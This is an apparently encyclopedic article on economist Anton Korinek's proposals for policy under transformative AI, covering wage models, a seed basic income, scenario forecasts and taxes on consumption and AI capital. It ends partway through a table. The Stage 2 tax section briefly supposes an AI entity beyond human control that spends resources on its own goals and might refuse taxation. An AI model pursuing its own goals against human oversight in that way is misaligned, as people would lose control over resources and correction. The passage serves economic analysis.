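# Anton Korinek's proposals for economic policy under transformative AI

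## Why Korinek expects labor to lose its central place in the economy

Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who writes about what governments should do if machines take over most of the work people now do for a living. His proposals, mostly from 2023 onward, cover income support, taxation and competition among AI companies. They all depend on his expectation that advanced AI would end the scarcity of labor. For roughly two centuries, human work has been the input that rich economies could not increase at will, and Korinek attributes today's high wages to that scarcity combined with technical progress.

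Korinek began as a specialist in financial crises. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, dates his change of subject to 2015, when he had just become a father and was watching AI improve quickly. At the University of Virginia he holds posts in the economics department and the Darden business school, and he co-directs the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative. The Joint Vienna Institute's biography, *Anton Korinek*, adds a fellowship at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the lead role on economics at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization. By June 2025 he also had a seat on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He took no pay for it, to keep his independence, as Hendrick (2025) reported in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*.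 In March 2026 Anthropic hired him, on leave from Virginia, to lead research on how transformative AI could change economic activity, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026). The dates matter because he proposes rules and taxes that would fall on firms like Anthropic. His 2023 article on democracy and his 2024 paper on economic policy came before both roles, while his June 2026 lecture at the Bank of England and his September 2026 scenario paper came after.

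### Three production functions

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as humans, and that robots able to do any physical job will soon follow. He compares three periods of economic history and gives each a production function, a formula for calculating total output, Y, from inputs. In all three formulas, A stands for technology and F for the rule that combines the inputs.

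Before the Industrial Revolution, output followed the formula Y = A F(T, L), where A is technology, T is land and L is labor. Technology hardly changed and the amount of land was fixed. Labor was what Korinek calls a reproducible factor, an input that can grow in quantity, because people had children. Population rose until the last worker produced just enough to live on. Land was valuable, and one more person added almost nothing to output.

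Industrialization changed the formula to Y = A F(K, L). Capital (K), such as machinery and buildings, was now the reproducible factor, and technology (A) improved steadily. Labor (L) grew too slowly to keep up and became the bottleneck. Output in the advanced countries rose about twentyfold, and wages rose with it.

With AGI the formula becomes Y = A F(K, L + M), where M is machines, meaning AI computing power and robots. M is added to L because one unit of M does exactly what one worker does, so employers have no reason to pay a person more than they would pay for the equivalent machine. Since M can grow without limit, human labor becomes as plentiful as machines.

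A numerical example, which is not Korinek's, illustrates the mechanism. Output is Y = K^0.4 (L + M)^0.6, technology is constant, and the economy starts with 100 units of capital (K), 100 workers (L) and no machines (M). Competitive employers pay each worker what the last worker adds to output, which here is 0.6 × Y / (L + M).

| | K | L | M | Output | Wage | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
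| Before AGI | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Machines arrive | 100 | 100 | 900 | 398 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Capital grows tenfold too | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 0.60 | 6% |

Adding 900 machines almost quadruples output. The wage falls from 0.60 to about 0.24 because the workforce, now mostly machines, is ten times as large but shares the same buildings and equipment. The labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to human workers, drops from about 60% in the US baseline Korinek uses to 6%.

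Workers have lost about 36 units of income in an economy that has gained 298. A transfer of 36 out of 398, or 9% of the new output, would restore their old income but give them none of the growth. Korinek thinks such a "small sliver" could compensate workers for their lost market value and leave nobody worse off, though he warns that politics may prevent it.

### A falling share without a falling wage

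In the last row of the table, K also rises tenfold. Output reaches 1,000 and the wage returns to 0.60, but labor's share stays at 6%.

The fall in the share is almost a matter of arithmetic. If machines do the same work for the same pay and outnumber people nine to one, people collect a tenth of what that work earns. The wage in the illustration depends on technology and on the ratio of K to L + M, so with technology fixed it falls only if machines multiply faster than the capital they work with. It is not obvious that they would. In the middle row the return on K has quadrupled, which is a strong reason to build more of it, and Korinek counts K as reproducible. A 2.5-fold improvement in technology, A, would also restore the wage without any extra capital, and he expects A to grow faster.

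Wages could still stay low if machines that replace workers kept getting cheaper relative to other capital. If they became ten times cheaper, investors seeking the best return would end up holding ten times as many of them per unit of K, and the wage would drop by 60%, as in the middle row. Korinek expects prices to fall steeply. A leading Nvidia chip cost around $60,000 when he wrote, and he was certain that the same computing power would cost much less within a few years.

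Inputs that nobody can reproduce would also hold wages down. Korinek names land, energy and raw materials, and suggests that housing, energy and food may become more expensive relative to wages. If fixed land gets a tenth of the weight in the illustration, taken from K, and everything else grows tenfold, the wage ends at about 0.48 instead of 0.60. The three formulas alone therefore don't support the 2024 claim that wages will shrink as machines accumulate. The claim also requires cheap machines or fixed resources, and technological progress too slow to offset their effect on wages.

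Korinek's later work points the same way. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model the US economy to 2030, with AI taking over cognitive tasks only and no leap in robotics. In their extreme scenario GDP ends up 32% above the path it would have followed without AI, and the labor share falls from 60% to 45%. Total labor income barely changes, since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60. What happens to the average wage depends on how readily capital expands when its return rises:

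- If each 1% rise in capital's rental rate brings 3% more capital, which is their central assumption, the average wage ends 9.7% above the no-AI path.
- If it brings only 1% more, the average wage ends 9.2% below.
- If capital arrives without limit at an unchanged return, the average wage ends 30% above.

The labor share falls to between 41% and 49% in all of these runs. Under the central assumption, pay in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) ends 11.5% below its no-AI path, while pay in other occupations ends about a third above it.

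In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) takes the stable total as confirmation that a collapsing labor share need not mean poorer workers. The arithmetic is right, but the share of GDP needed to compensate workers may still be large. Holding cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level in the extreme scenario would take about 9% of GDP (the match with the illustration is a coincidence), and Korinek and colleagues say that transfers of that size in response to technological change have no precedent. Tabarrok replies that much of the adjustment happens without retraining anyone, as accountants retire and young people choose nursing instead, but he concedes that this does little by 2030. The result is far worse with middling AI that mostly replaces workers, no new tasks for people and capital that is slow to expand. GDP then rises by 7.2%, and compensating cognitive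 workers would use up 84% of the gain.

### Comparative advantage and the horses

Comparative advantage, an old idea from trade theory, seems to contradict this reasoning. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may one day beat people at every task, but uses this idea to explain why he thinks most people could still keep well-paid jobs. Comparative advantage means being better at one thing relative to the other things one could do, so everybody has one in something, including people who are worse than everyone else at everything. Smith's example is a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because an hour of typing would take an hour away from his deal-making.

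The scarce resource for AI is compute, the computing power used to train and run it. In an example from Smith's 2026 repost of the essay, a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value running a doctor's appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute would produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering. So the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, even though the AI is five times better at medicine.

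Korinek accepts the principle of comparative advantage but argues that it doesn't show what will happen to wages. It implies that people and machines both gain from trade, but not how those gains will change over time. Under AGI, the terms of trade (what human work can buy in exchange for machine work) may turn sharply against people. He points out that horses still have a comparative advantage over humans, yet the combustion engine wiped out much of their economic value.

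A change to Smith's example illustrates Korinek's point. If compute became so plentiful that its next-best use was worth $100 instead of $2,000, competition would bring the price of an AI appointment down to about $100, and a doctor who delivers a fifth of the value could charge about $20. She would still have a comparative advantage, but her fee would fall by nine tenths. Smith argues that compute will never become this plentiful because a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for it. He may be right, but that is a claim about demand that doesn't follow from comparative advantage.

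Smith's own account of the horses brings him closer to Korinek than their dispute suggests. He argues that horses lost out because they competed with other uses for urban land and human time. People and AI compete for energy in the same way, and AI's owners could in principle bid its price beyond what ordinary people can pay. In the repost, he stresses that he only ever said good jobs were possible. They depend on a limit that applies to AI but not to humans, such as a shortage of compute or legal restrictions on the land and energy that data centers may use. Korinek's third formula lets M grow without such a limit. The two therefore disagree about whether something will limit M, which is partly a political choice.

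### The jobs that would remain

Korinek does not expect human work to vanish when AGI arrives. He gives eight reasons why some of it would survive, and regards four of them as temporary barriers:

- **Production and diffusion lags.** Building and installing enough machines takes time. Consultants and car workers may lose their jobs sooner than government employees, because competition pushes their employers harder.
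- **Implicit knowledge.** Machines need practice to learn what nobody has written down, and small trades such as restoring antique clocks may hold out longer.
- **Trust.** Many clients will want a person in the room. Doctors and lawyers may end up as a "human veneer" that passes on an AI's advice.
- **Law.** Judges, legislators and company officers currently have to be natural persons.

The other four reasons have their roots in what people value:

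- **Authentic connection.** Parents may want human carers for their children, and patients a therapist who has known pain.
- **Human identity.** Soccer fans and ballet audiences come to see other humans reach their limits.
- **Religion.** Many believers hold that only a being with a soul can perform certain acts.
- **AI alignment.** Somebody has to judge whether AI systems behave as people intend, and Korinek thinks that this takes human preferences more than intelligence.

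Korinek doubts that even these eight will last. Customers who insist on a human would have to give up a machine service that improves every year, and AI may learn to reproduce human values well enough to weaken the case for human overseers. He doesn't estimate the size of any of the eight, so it is unclear whether they would employ 2% of today's workforce or 40%.

Korinek's Bank of England lecture, *Transformative AI* (2026), repeats the same eight but also names the "human touch" as a bottleneck in an economy where machine-made goods keep getting cheaper. By the logic of his three ages, the price of the bottleneck input rises. If a much richer population still wants human company and care, the people who provide it could earn rather well, but the 2024 paper gives that possibility little attention.

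### Eight challenges for economic policy

Korinek draws eight policy challenges from this analysis:

1. the distribution of income
2. education and skills
3. political and social stability
4. macroeconomic policy, both monetary and fiscal
5. antitrust and other rules for markets
6. patents, copyright and other intellectual property
7. the environment
8. the global governance of AI

Korinek proposes income support, and taxes to fund it, to address income distribution. He also discusses a conflict between competition and safety that arises in antitrust and global governance. He treats the other five policy areas more briefly.

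Korinek argues that AGI would by definition match the skills that universities teach for the job market, so much of the financial return to a degree would disappear and demand for higher education would fall. Until AGI arrives, he would teach people to work with AI and to recognize when its output needs human judgment. He expects schooling to keep its civic value afterward.

The worry about political stability comes from Bell and Korinek's *AI's Economic Peril* (2023), which describes a feedback loop in which inequality undermines democracy and a weaker democracy then adopts policies that widen inequality. Their remedies include steering AI toward tools that assist workers, giving workers more power, and ending tax rules that favor automation. In their 2024 summary for Brookings, *AI's economic peril to democracy*, they also warn against making social benefits conditional on work.

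Patents and copyright make ideas artificially scarce to reward the people who produce them. Korinek thinks this system may work poorly once AGI can produce inventions rapidly, and that it could concentrate wealth among AI's developers and owners. He would reconsider who owns AI-generated work, what counts as original and how long protection should last.

He worries about the environment because of the growth he expects. Energy use could rise much faster than the single-digit annual rates now forecast for advanced countries, and each extra ton of carbon does more harm as emissions increase. AI might speed up work on fusion and other clean energy, but he does not count on that to solve the problem.

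His largest additions since then concern macroeconomic policy. In 2024 he argued that central banks would need new measures of slack, such as how intensively firms use their computing capacity, because unemployment would be a weaker guide to inflation. In the Bank of England lecture, he says heavy investment in AI pushes up the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy, while anxious workers who save more push it down. He calls monetary policy a "blunt instrument" for responding to job losses that cut spending in particular sectors, because a rate cut affects every borrower and cannot target the households that have lost their pay. He would use fiscal policy to help those households and leave the central bank to manage the economy as a whole.

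## Planning income support before anyone knows whether it will be needed

On 1 November 2023 the US Senate held an AI Insight Forum on the workforce, a listening session under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Korinek (2023), in *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, his written statement to the forum, made no attempt to forecast what AI would do to jobs. Experts disagreed so widely, he argued, that the government should avoid betting on any single forecast and choose policies that would work in several futures. He described three:

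- In the historical scenario, AI follows the path of the steam engine and electricity. It automates some tasks, opens up others and raises productivity.
- In the baseline scenario, AI matches people at all work tasks in 20 years.
- In the aggressive scenario, AI can do all cognitive work within five years, which means by late 2028. Office workers lose their jobs first because robots need time to catch up.

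Korinek said he was highly uncertain and gave each of his three scenarios a probability of at least 10%. These minimums don't show which scenario he thought most likely, but two of the scenarios include AGI within 20 years, so together they imply at least a 20% chance of it. That is enough to support his argument for planning ahead, since people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely.

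Planning is difficult because the three futures call for different policies. In the historical scenario, Korinek would mostly continue with education and add rules against new harms such as excessive workplace surveillance. He warned that in the other two, AGI without fundamental reforms "would likely deliver mass impoverishment".

### A small payment that can grow

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Korinek opposes a large UBI for now because existing benefits reach people in need more accurately and at lower cost. Korinek and Juelfs (2022) calculated in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* that paying every American $1,000 a month would have used almost all federal revenue.

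Korinek proposes a "seed UBI", a token payment that starts now and can grow later. He doesn't name an amount, so the figures here are only illustrations. The US has roughly 270 million adults and, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an economy of over $30 trillion a year. Paying each adult $10 a month would cost roughly $30 billion a year, or 0.1% of GDP. Paying each adult $1,000 a month would cost roughly $3 trillion a year, or 10%.

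The purpose of the token payment, which would be too small to live on, is to set up a system with rules on who qualifies, a way of reaching them (perhaps through Social Security) and a source of money. Korinek says this takes a long time and that AI may not leave much time to do it. The government could also use the system to send out money after a natural disaster or in a recession. In principle it could draw up the list of recipients without paying anyone, but even a small monthly payment would show whom the system fails to reach.

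The payment should then grow automatically if one of the AGI scenarios comes about and people need the money. Korinek doesn't tell the senators which statistic would trigger the increases, leaving that to a later plan that would tie benefits to "economic developments, productivity growth, and the pace of automation". His earlier paper with Juelfs proposes a specific index, the part of national income that does not go to workers, such as profits and rent, because that part should grow if machines replace labor. Neither text specifies the starting amount, whether there would be a maximum, or which existing benefits the payment would replace as it grew.

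### What Congress did with the two recommendations

Korinek asked the Senate for a commission of AI experts and economists to work out how each scenario would affect workers, whether the existing safety net would protect them, and how to pay for a better one. He also asked for an order requiring the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services to produce, within 12 months, an operational plan for the reforms an AGI scenario might require.

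The closest Congress has come to the first is the *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026*, which senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds introduced on 11 March 2026. Rounds had co-hosted the forum. A House version followed in April, according to *Rep. Jacobs, Rep. Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers* (2026). In July, more than two and a half years after Korinek's statement, Sen. Mark Warner (2026) still described the commission as one he had introduced legislation to establish.

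The commission would review safety net programs, unemployment insurance and taxation, as Korinek wanted. But the bill doesn't mention AGI or require separate scenarios. The commission would estimate job changes in each industry five and ten years ahead and say how confident it was, which comes close to the single forecast that Korinek advised against. The bill also has no counterpart to his 12-month plan. The Treasury would get a nonvoting seat and 60 days to assess the final report, and Health and Human Services would get no seat.

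The Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, a private body hosted by the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, has adopted more of Korinek's method. It can only advise, but it plans to write policy playbooks for "multiple possible AI futures".

### Whether support should depend on work

Korinek and Juelfs argue against the many proposals that would pay people for public service or some other contribution in a world with little work. They imagine a planner who maximizes total well-being. As machines produce more, this planner lets people stop working, beginning with those who produce least and like their jobs least, because society loses little when they stop. Work requirements would do the opposite by pushing these people into jobs.

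Korinek and Juelfs don't count it as a loss to the economy if someone quits after receiving a UBI, because only financial pressure had made the job worthwhile. They add that quitting makes labor scarcer, which raises wages for everyone who stays. This wage gain would fade just when a UBI mattered most, because employers won't pay a worker more than the cost of a machine that does the same job.

They allow two exceptions. Work may benefit other people, for instance by building social ties or keeping politics stable. Workers may also underestimate what a job does for them, such as giving structure to the day. In either case, subsidizing work could make sense, at least during the transition, though they expect society to find better ways of providing these things in the long run. They point out that unemployment tends to harm people's health and families, while retirement on average makes people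 happier, so the social setting must matter as well as the absence of work.

The comparison with retirees doesn't fully support Korinek and Juelfs's argument. Retirees have usually had a career, and their friends are retiring too. A 22-year-old who has never had a job is in a different position. Korinek and Juelfs concede that it may take a new generation to embrace life without work.

Some politicians would rather guarantee jobs than income. In August 2026 Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to do this in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Like the seed UBI, the bill prepares for mass unemployment that may never come. Its money would go to jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

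### Two speakers who expected less disruption

Other participants in the 2023 forum thought there was much less to prepare for. In ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With*, Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, supported better help for displaced workers but expected job losses to be "very manageable". He argued that automation lowers costs, which raises wages and cuts prices, so people buy more and firms hire more. He answered the idea of AGI within five years by quoting the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who compared such forecasts to seeing a better combustion engine and concluding that warp drives are around the corner.

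In his statement, Strain (2023), an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, argued from the historical record that policy should encourage work. US unemployment showed no upward trend over five decades that brought the personal computer, the internet and factory robots. He granted that technology had eliminated many middle-wage jobs in offices and factories, but new ones had appeared, such as heating mechanics and computer support specialists. Sixty percent of the jobs Americans held in 2018 had not been invented in 1940.

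Korinek answered this in his own statement. He wrote that every new job combines abilities people already had, so machines with all those abilities would be as good as people at the new jobs too. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives the example of prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. It draws on people's existing abilities to decide what they want, write a request, read the result and judge whether to try again.

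Strain's 60% would be expected whether or not Korinek is right. Until now machines have lacked most human abilities, so displaced workers still had abilities that employers would pay for. The record can't show what happens once they don't. It is also less reassuring than the 60% suggests. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that the creation of new tasks for workers roughly kept pace with automation between 1947 and 1987, but ran at only about half its rate over the next 30 years.

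However, Korinek's argument only explains what would follow if machines acquired every human ability, and gives no reason to think they will. Atkinson is right to focus his criticism on that assumption. But doubting a five-year forecast isn't enough to refute the case for a seed UBI, because AGI in 20 years would call for the same preparations. He would have to show that AGI is very unlikely even by the 2040s.

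### When wages would collapse, and when they might recover

Korinek and Suh turned the three scenarios into a model and added a fourth. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by the computing power a machine needs to do each one. As computers improve, machines take over harder and harder tasks. Automation lowers wages by crowding workers into the tasks that remain, while investment raises wages by giving those workers more capital to work with.

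| Case | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A little more each year, never everything | Rise indefinitely, with output growing about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Everything by year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | Everything by year 5 | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A great deal very soon, but never everything | Collapse early, then start to recover around year 9 |

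Wages "collapse" here when they fall to the cost of using a machine for the same work. In both AGI cases, this happens before machines can do everything, so a government that waited for full automation would act too late.

The seed UBI is poorly suited to the bout of automation, a scenario that does not appear in the Senate statement. People would need a large payment within a few years and a much smaller one once wages recovered. But a payment indexed to non-labor income would probably not shrink at that point, because investment in machines would still be adding to that income.

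### The 2026 scenarios

The September 2026 scenario paper by Korinek and four coauthors uses a model with five settings for AI: how many tasks it can affect, how widely people use it, how much it speeds up the work, how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one, and how many new tasks it creates for people. Two more settings control how hard it is for displaced cognitive workers to get hired in other fields and how quickly employers there advertise jobs. All three scenarios start from estimates of AI use in mid-2026. This time Korinek and his coauthors do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

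| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
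| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model. The median results were close to the substantial scenario.

In the extreme scenario, total labor income barely changes, but its distribution shifts substantially. Cognitive occupations employ about a fifth fewer people at lower pay, and their combined wages fall by 31%. Combined wages in other occupations rise by nearly the same amount of money. Construction wages rise, for example, because faster design and permitting lead to more projects, and former office workers are slow to move into building jobs. Nearly all of the increase in GDP goes to the owners of capital, whose income ends up 81% higher than it would have been without AI.

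Tabarrok reads the stable total as a sign that less redistribution is needed. He ran the paper's code out to ten years and found that workers as a group would need a net transfer only in the modest scenario. Compensating the cognitive workers who lose out would cost about 9% of GDP in the extreme scenario, and he proposes helping them by moving taxes from wages to consumption. If workers account for 45% of consumption, each dollar of tax moved saves them 55 cents, so a shift worth 5% of GDP would leave them better off by 2.75% of GDP. As precedents for large transfers, he cites US unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain's compensation to slaveowners after abolition, which came to roughly 5%.

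The precedents are well short of 9%, and Britain paid only once. The tax shift is also poorly targeted. It would benefit an electrician whose pay had risen by a third as well as an accountant whose salary had been cut, but it would give nothing to an accountant with no salary. Tabarrok accepts that the unemployed would still need payments.

Anthropic's summary lists policy responses, business cycles, financial disruption and highly capable robots among the model's omissions. Falling incomes never reduce spending in the model, so mass layoffs can't cause a recession. Displaced workers who change occupations immediately earn the full wage in their new one, whereas studies of real displaced workers find losses of 10% to 20%, mostly among those who switch. Some outside reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, but more than one argued that the model may understate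 how much AI could speed up technological progress.

The 2026 model's results look much milder than the 2023 warning of "mass impoverishment", but they are not a retraction of it. The warning was about what AGI would do without reform, with robots eventually doing physical work too. The 2026 model stops after three and a half years, when AI does about half of today's cognitive work and robots are much as they are now. Electricians and nurses do well in the model because no machine competes with them, but they would lose that protection if capable robots arrived.

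For the years to 2030, though, the new figures weaken the case for a universal payment. Korinek and Juelfs prefer a UBI to targeted benefits once the vast majority of people need support. In the extreme scenario, the losses fall on cognitive workers while everyone else's wages rise by a third, so by Korinek and Juelfs's standard, generous unemployment benefits would be a better response. The 2026 paper lists basic income alongside retraining and other support without recommending one over the others.

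### Would the seed grow enough?

The 2026 figures can also be used to test the rule for expanding the payment. Suppose the government had started paying every adult $10 a month in mid-2026. The table shows the monthly payment in 2030, in constant dollars, under two rules. The first follows Korinek and Juelfs. The second, invented for comparison, divides 30% of any capital income above its no-AI path among adults.

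| Rule | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment grows in line with capital income | $11 | $13 | $19 |
| Adults share 30% of the extra capital income | $40 | $235 | $1,000 |

A token payment indexed to non-labor income remains a token payment, even in an economy growing by 15% a year. The second rule responds to the size of the change, but nobody can observe how much capital would have earned without AI. Congress would have to agree on a baseline in advance, and people would argue about it every year.

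Using the unemployment rate as the trigger would avoid that argument and fit the current interest in labor statistics. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes two senators, one from each party, pushing for better figures on AI and jobs. But unemployment can stay low even when AI cuts wages sharply. When Korinek and his coauthors reran the extreme scenario with wages free to fall at once, pay for cognitive work ended 42% lower than it would have been without AI, but overall unemployment was also lower, at 3.1%, so a payment tied to unemployment would not have grown.

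## Raising revenue when wages are no longer the main tax base

Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about a tenth of GDP, and the government would need the money just as its main source of revenue was shrinking. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lee Lockwood, also an economist at the University of Virginia, ask what could replace taxes on work if machines, including robots, did essentially all economically valuable work. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor, mostly through payroll and income taxes, according to their shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026).

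Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In Stage 1, machines take over more and more of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In Stage 2, AGI systems also use a growing share of resources themselves, for instance by building data centers and power plants that serve no human customer. Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes in Stage 1 and on a tax on the AGI systems' capital in Stage 2.

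### Normal returns and economic rents

Under standard tax theory, governments should raise most of their revenue from taxes on earnings and broad taxes on consumption, and should not tax the normal return on capital. The normal return is just enough to make an investment worthwhile, given its risk. Any return above that is economic rent, which a government can tax without discouraging the investment.

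Suppose an investor will build a data center only if she expects to earn at least 8%. If the data center would return exactly 8%, a tax that takes a quarter of the return leaves her with 6%, so she puts her money elsewhere. If it would return 20%, the 12 points above her minimum are rent. The government could take half of that rent and she would still build, because she would earn 14%.

A cash-flow tax can separate rent from the normal return without anyone having to measure either. Suppose the tax rate is 25% and an investor needs a return of 8%. She deducts the full cost of a project that costs 100 at once, which saves her 25 in tax, so she puts in 75. If the project pays back 108, she owes 27 and keeps 81, which is 8% more than her 75. If it pays back 120, she keeps 90, which is 9 more than she needed. Without the tax she would have had 12 more than she needed, so the government has taken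 a quarter of the rent and none of the normal return.

This only works if the government also shares losses at the same rate, which Korinek and Lockwood consider hard to put into practice. A high return may also be a reward for taking a risk. They still expect rents to become more worth taxing as labor's share of income falls. Their examples are land, radio spectrum, orbital slots, unique datasets and the monopoly profits of AI companies. Taxing only land and other natural resources would raise little revenue. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite an estimate that these resources generate less than 5% of national income.

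### Stage 1: from wages to consumption

When labor receives 60% of output, a 30% tax on wages raises 18% of output. When labor receives 20%, the same tax raises 6%. The government can raise the rate, but people then work less. Korinek and Lockwood derive the most that a labor tax could ever raise:

maximum revenue as a share of output = s / (1 + εs)

Here s is the labor share and ε measures how strongly hours of work respond to take-home pay. With an illustrative ε of 0.5, the maximum revenue is 46% of output at a 60% labor share and 18% at a 20% share. Raising that 18% would take a tax rate of 91%, while a 30% tax raises the same share of output today.

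Revenue in dollars could still stay level, because total wages need not fall when labor's share of income does. That would be enough for a government whose costs stayed flat, but it would fall short if the government also had to support people who had lost their wages, or wanted them to share in economic growth.

Owners of capital pay a consumption tax when they spend. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax at rate t has the same effect as a tax on labor income plus a one-time tax on existing wealth, both at rate t / (1 + t). With a 25% consumption tax, someone with 100 in wages and 100 in savings can buy goods priced at 160 before tax. A 20% tax on her wages and a one-time 20% tax on her savings would also leave her with 160.

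A consumption tax doesn't penalize saving, provided the rate stays constant. If the tax takes 20% of spending, someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods today, or invest the money at 10% and buy $88 worth next year, so waiting still earns 10%. A 20% tax on capital income would reduce that return to 8%.

Much of the redistribution from a consumption tax comes from its hidden tax on existing wealth. An open levy on wealth would look like expropriation, and investors would fear another one. A surprise increase in the consumption tax has the same effect as such a levy, and it would also fall on retirees who had already paid income tax on the wages they saved.

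Korinek and Lockwood estimate that replacing all current US taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%. Also paying every adult $1,000 a month would push the rate above 50% if consumption stayed at two-thirds of GDP. At such rates, people would have strong reasons to evade the tax or do more for themselves at home. Korinek and Lockwood would respond by taxing some goods more than others, and by adding a modest tax on capital income if the consumption tax could not go high enough.

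They also prove that replacing a capital income tax with a higher consumption tax can leave everyone better off. The proof assumes that people's earning ability stays constant and that they can borrow freely. Neither is true of a clerk who has just lost her job to AI, and they acknowledge in the appendix that equal payments to everyone might leave some people worse off if these assumptions fail.

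### Taxing the chatbot but not the business

AI companies bill by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose taxing these bills. At a rate of 10%, a household would pay 10 cents in tax on $1 of tokens. This is a sales tax on one product, so it suits Stage 1.

Suppose an accounting firm can prepare a tax return with either $10 of tokens or $10.50 of clerical work. Without a tax, it uses the AI. A 10% tax on the firm's tokens raises the cost of using AI to $11, so the firm switches to clerical work. The return costs 50 cents more to produce, and the token tax raises nothing. If the government instead taxed what the client pays, the firm would keep using AI and the tax would raise revenue. Korinek and Lockwood therefore want AI taxes in Stage 1 to fall only on final users.

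Irwin and colleagues accept this exemption for businesses, but they also present the token tax as a type of robot tax, meant to remove the incentive to replace people with AI. The tax can't do that if the businesses replacing workers don't pay it. An ordinary value-added tax would cover both the household's chatbot and the accounting firm's services, so it is unclear what a separate token tax would add.

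*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists two American proposals, a per-token charge suggested by the investor Mark Cuban and a 3% levy on revenue from AI models suggested by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Both would break Korinek and Lockwood's rule unless they exempted business customers. Companies could also reduce what they owe under a fixed per-token charge, because they decide how their models divide text into tokens. And because token prices have fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year, a fixed charge would quickly grow relative to the price. A tax set as a percentage of the bill would largely avoid both problems.

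### Stage 2: harvesting from AGI

Consumption taxes raise little if most of what machines produce never reaches a consumer. Korinek and Lockwood model an extreme version of this:

- One AI entity owns all the capital, and output is proportional to capital.
- The entity spends part of the output on its own goals. The government cannot tax this spending, and people get nothing from it.
- The government taxes what is left at a constant rate, and people live entirely on the revenue. The entity reinvests the rest.
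- The government chooses the rate that is best for people over time. It gives the entity's own interests no weight.

A high tax gives people more now but slows the growth of the stock that will pay for everything later. Korinek and Lockwood compare the choice to harvesting a growing tree. In their basic version, the best tax rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to well-being next year compared with this year. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%.

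Suppose the stock is 100 and the net return is 20% after the entity's own spending. A 4% tax applies to the whole 120, not just the 20 of growth, so people receive 4.8 and the remaining 115.2 is next year's stock. The 4% tax therefore takes 24% of the year's return.

The 4% rate comes from a convenient assumption about preferences, logarithmic utility, under which the return on capital doesn't affect the best rate. In a footnote, Korinek and Lockwood give the rate for people who care more about keeping their living standards even over time, which they call the empirically most relevant case. In their example, with the same 20% return, the best rate is about 11%, because people who expect to be far richer later take more now.

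| | 4% tax | 11% tax |
|---|---|---|
| People's income in the first year | 4.8 | 13.2 |
| Annual growth of the stock | 15.2% | 6.8% |
| People's income 10 years later | 20 | 25 |
| People's income 30 years later | 335 | 95 |

In this version the tax rate also depends on how productive the AI is. A return of 50% would raise the rate to 20%. The claim that human patience alone determines the tax therefore holds only in the special case.

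The model also assumes that the entity pays its taxes. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a comment on an earlier draft, the Harvard Business School economist Weinzierl (2025) asks why an AI beyond human control would allow anyone to tax it, and doubts that taxation would mean much in such a world. The published paper offers other readings of the model. In one that avoids this objection, the "entity" stands for a few human owners who already consume all they want and reinvest the rest. Courts and tax offices could still make them pay. But on that reading Stage 2 requires only very rich people who save nearly everything, not autonomous machines, so it could begin much earlier than its name suggests.

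### Which instruments come first

Korinek and Lockwood place the main proposals for sharing AI's gains in this order:

| Proposal | When | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign wealth fund: a state fund that owns shares in AI companies | Before Stage 1 | Its income rises automatically if AI succeeds |
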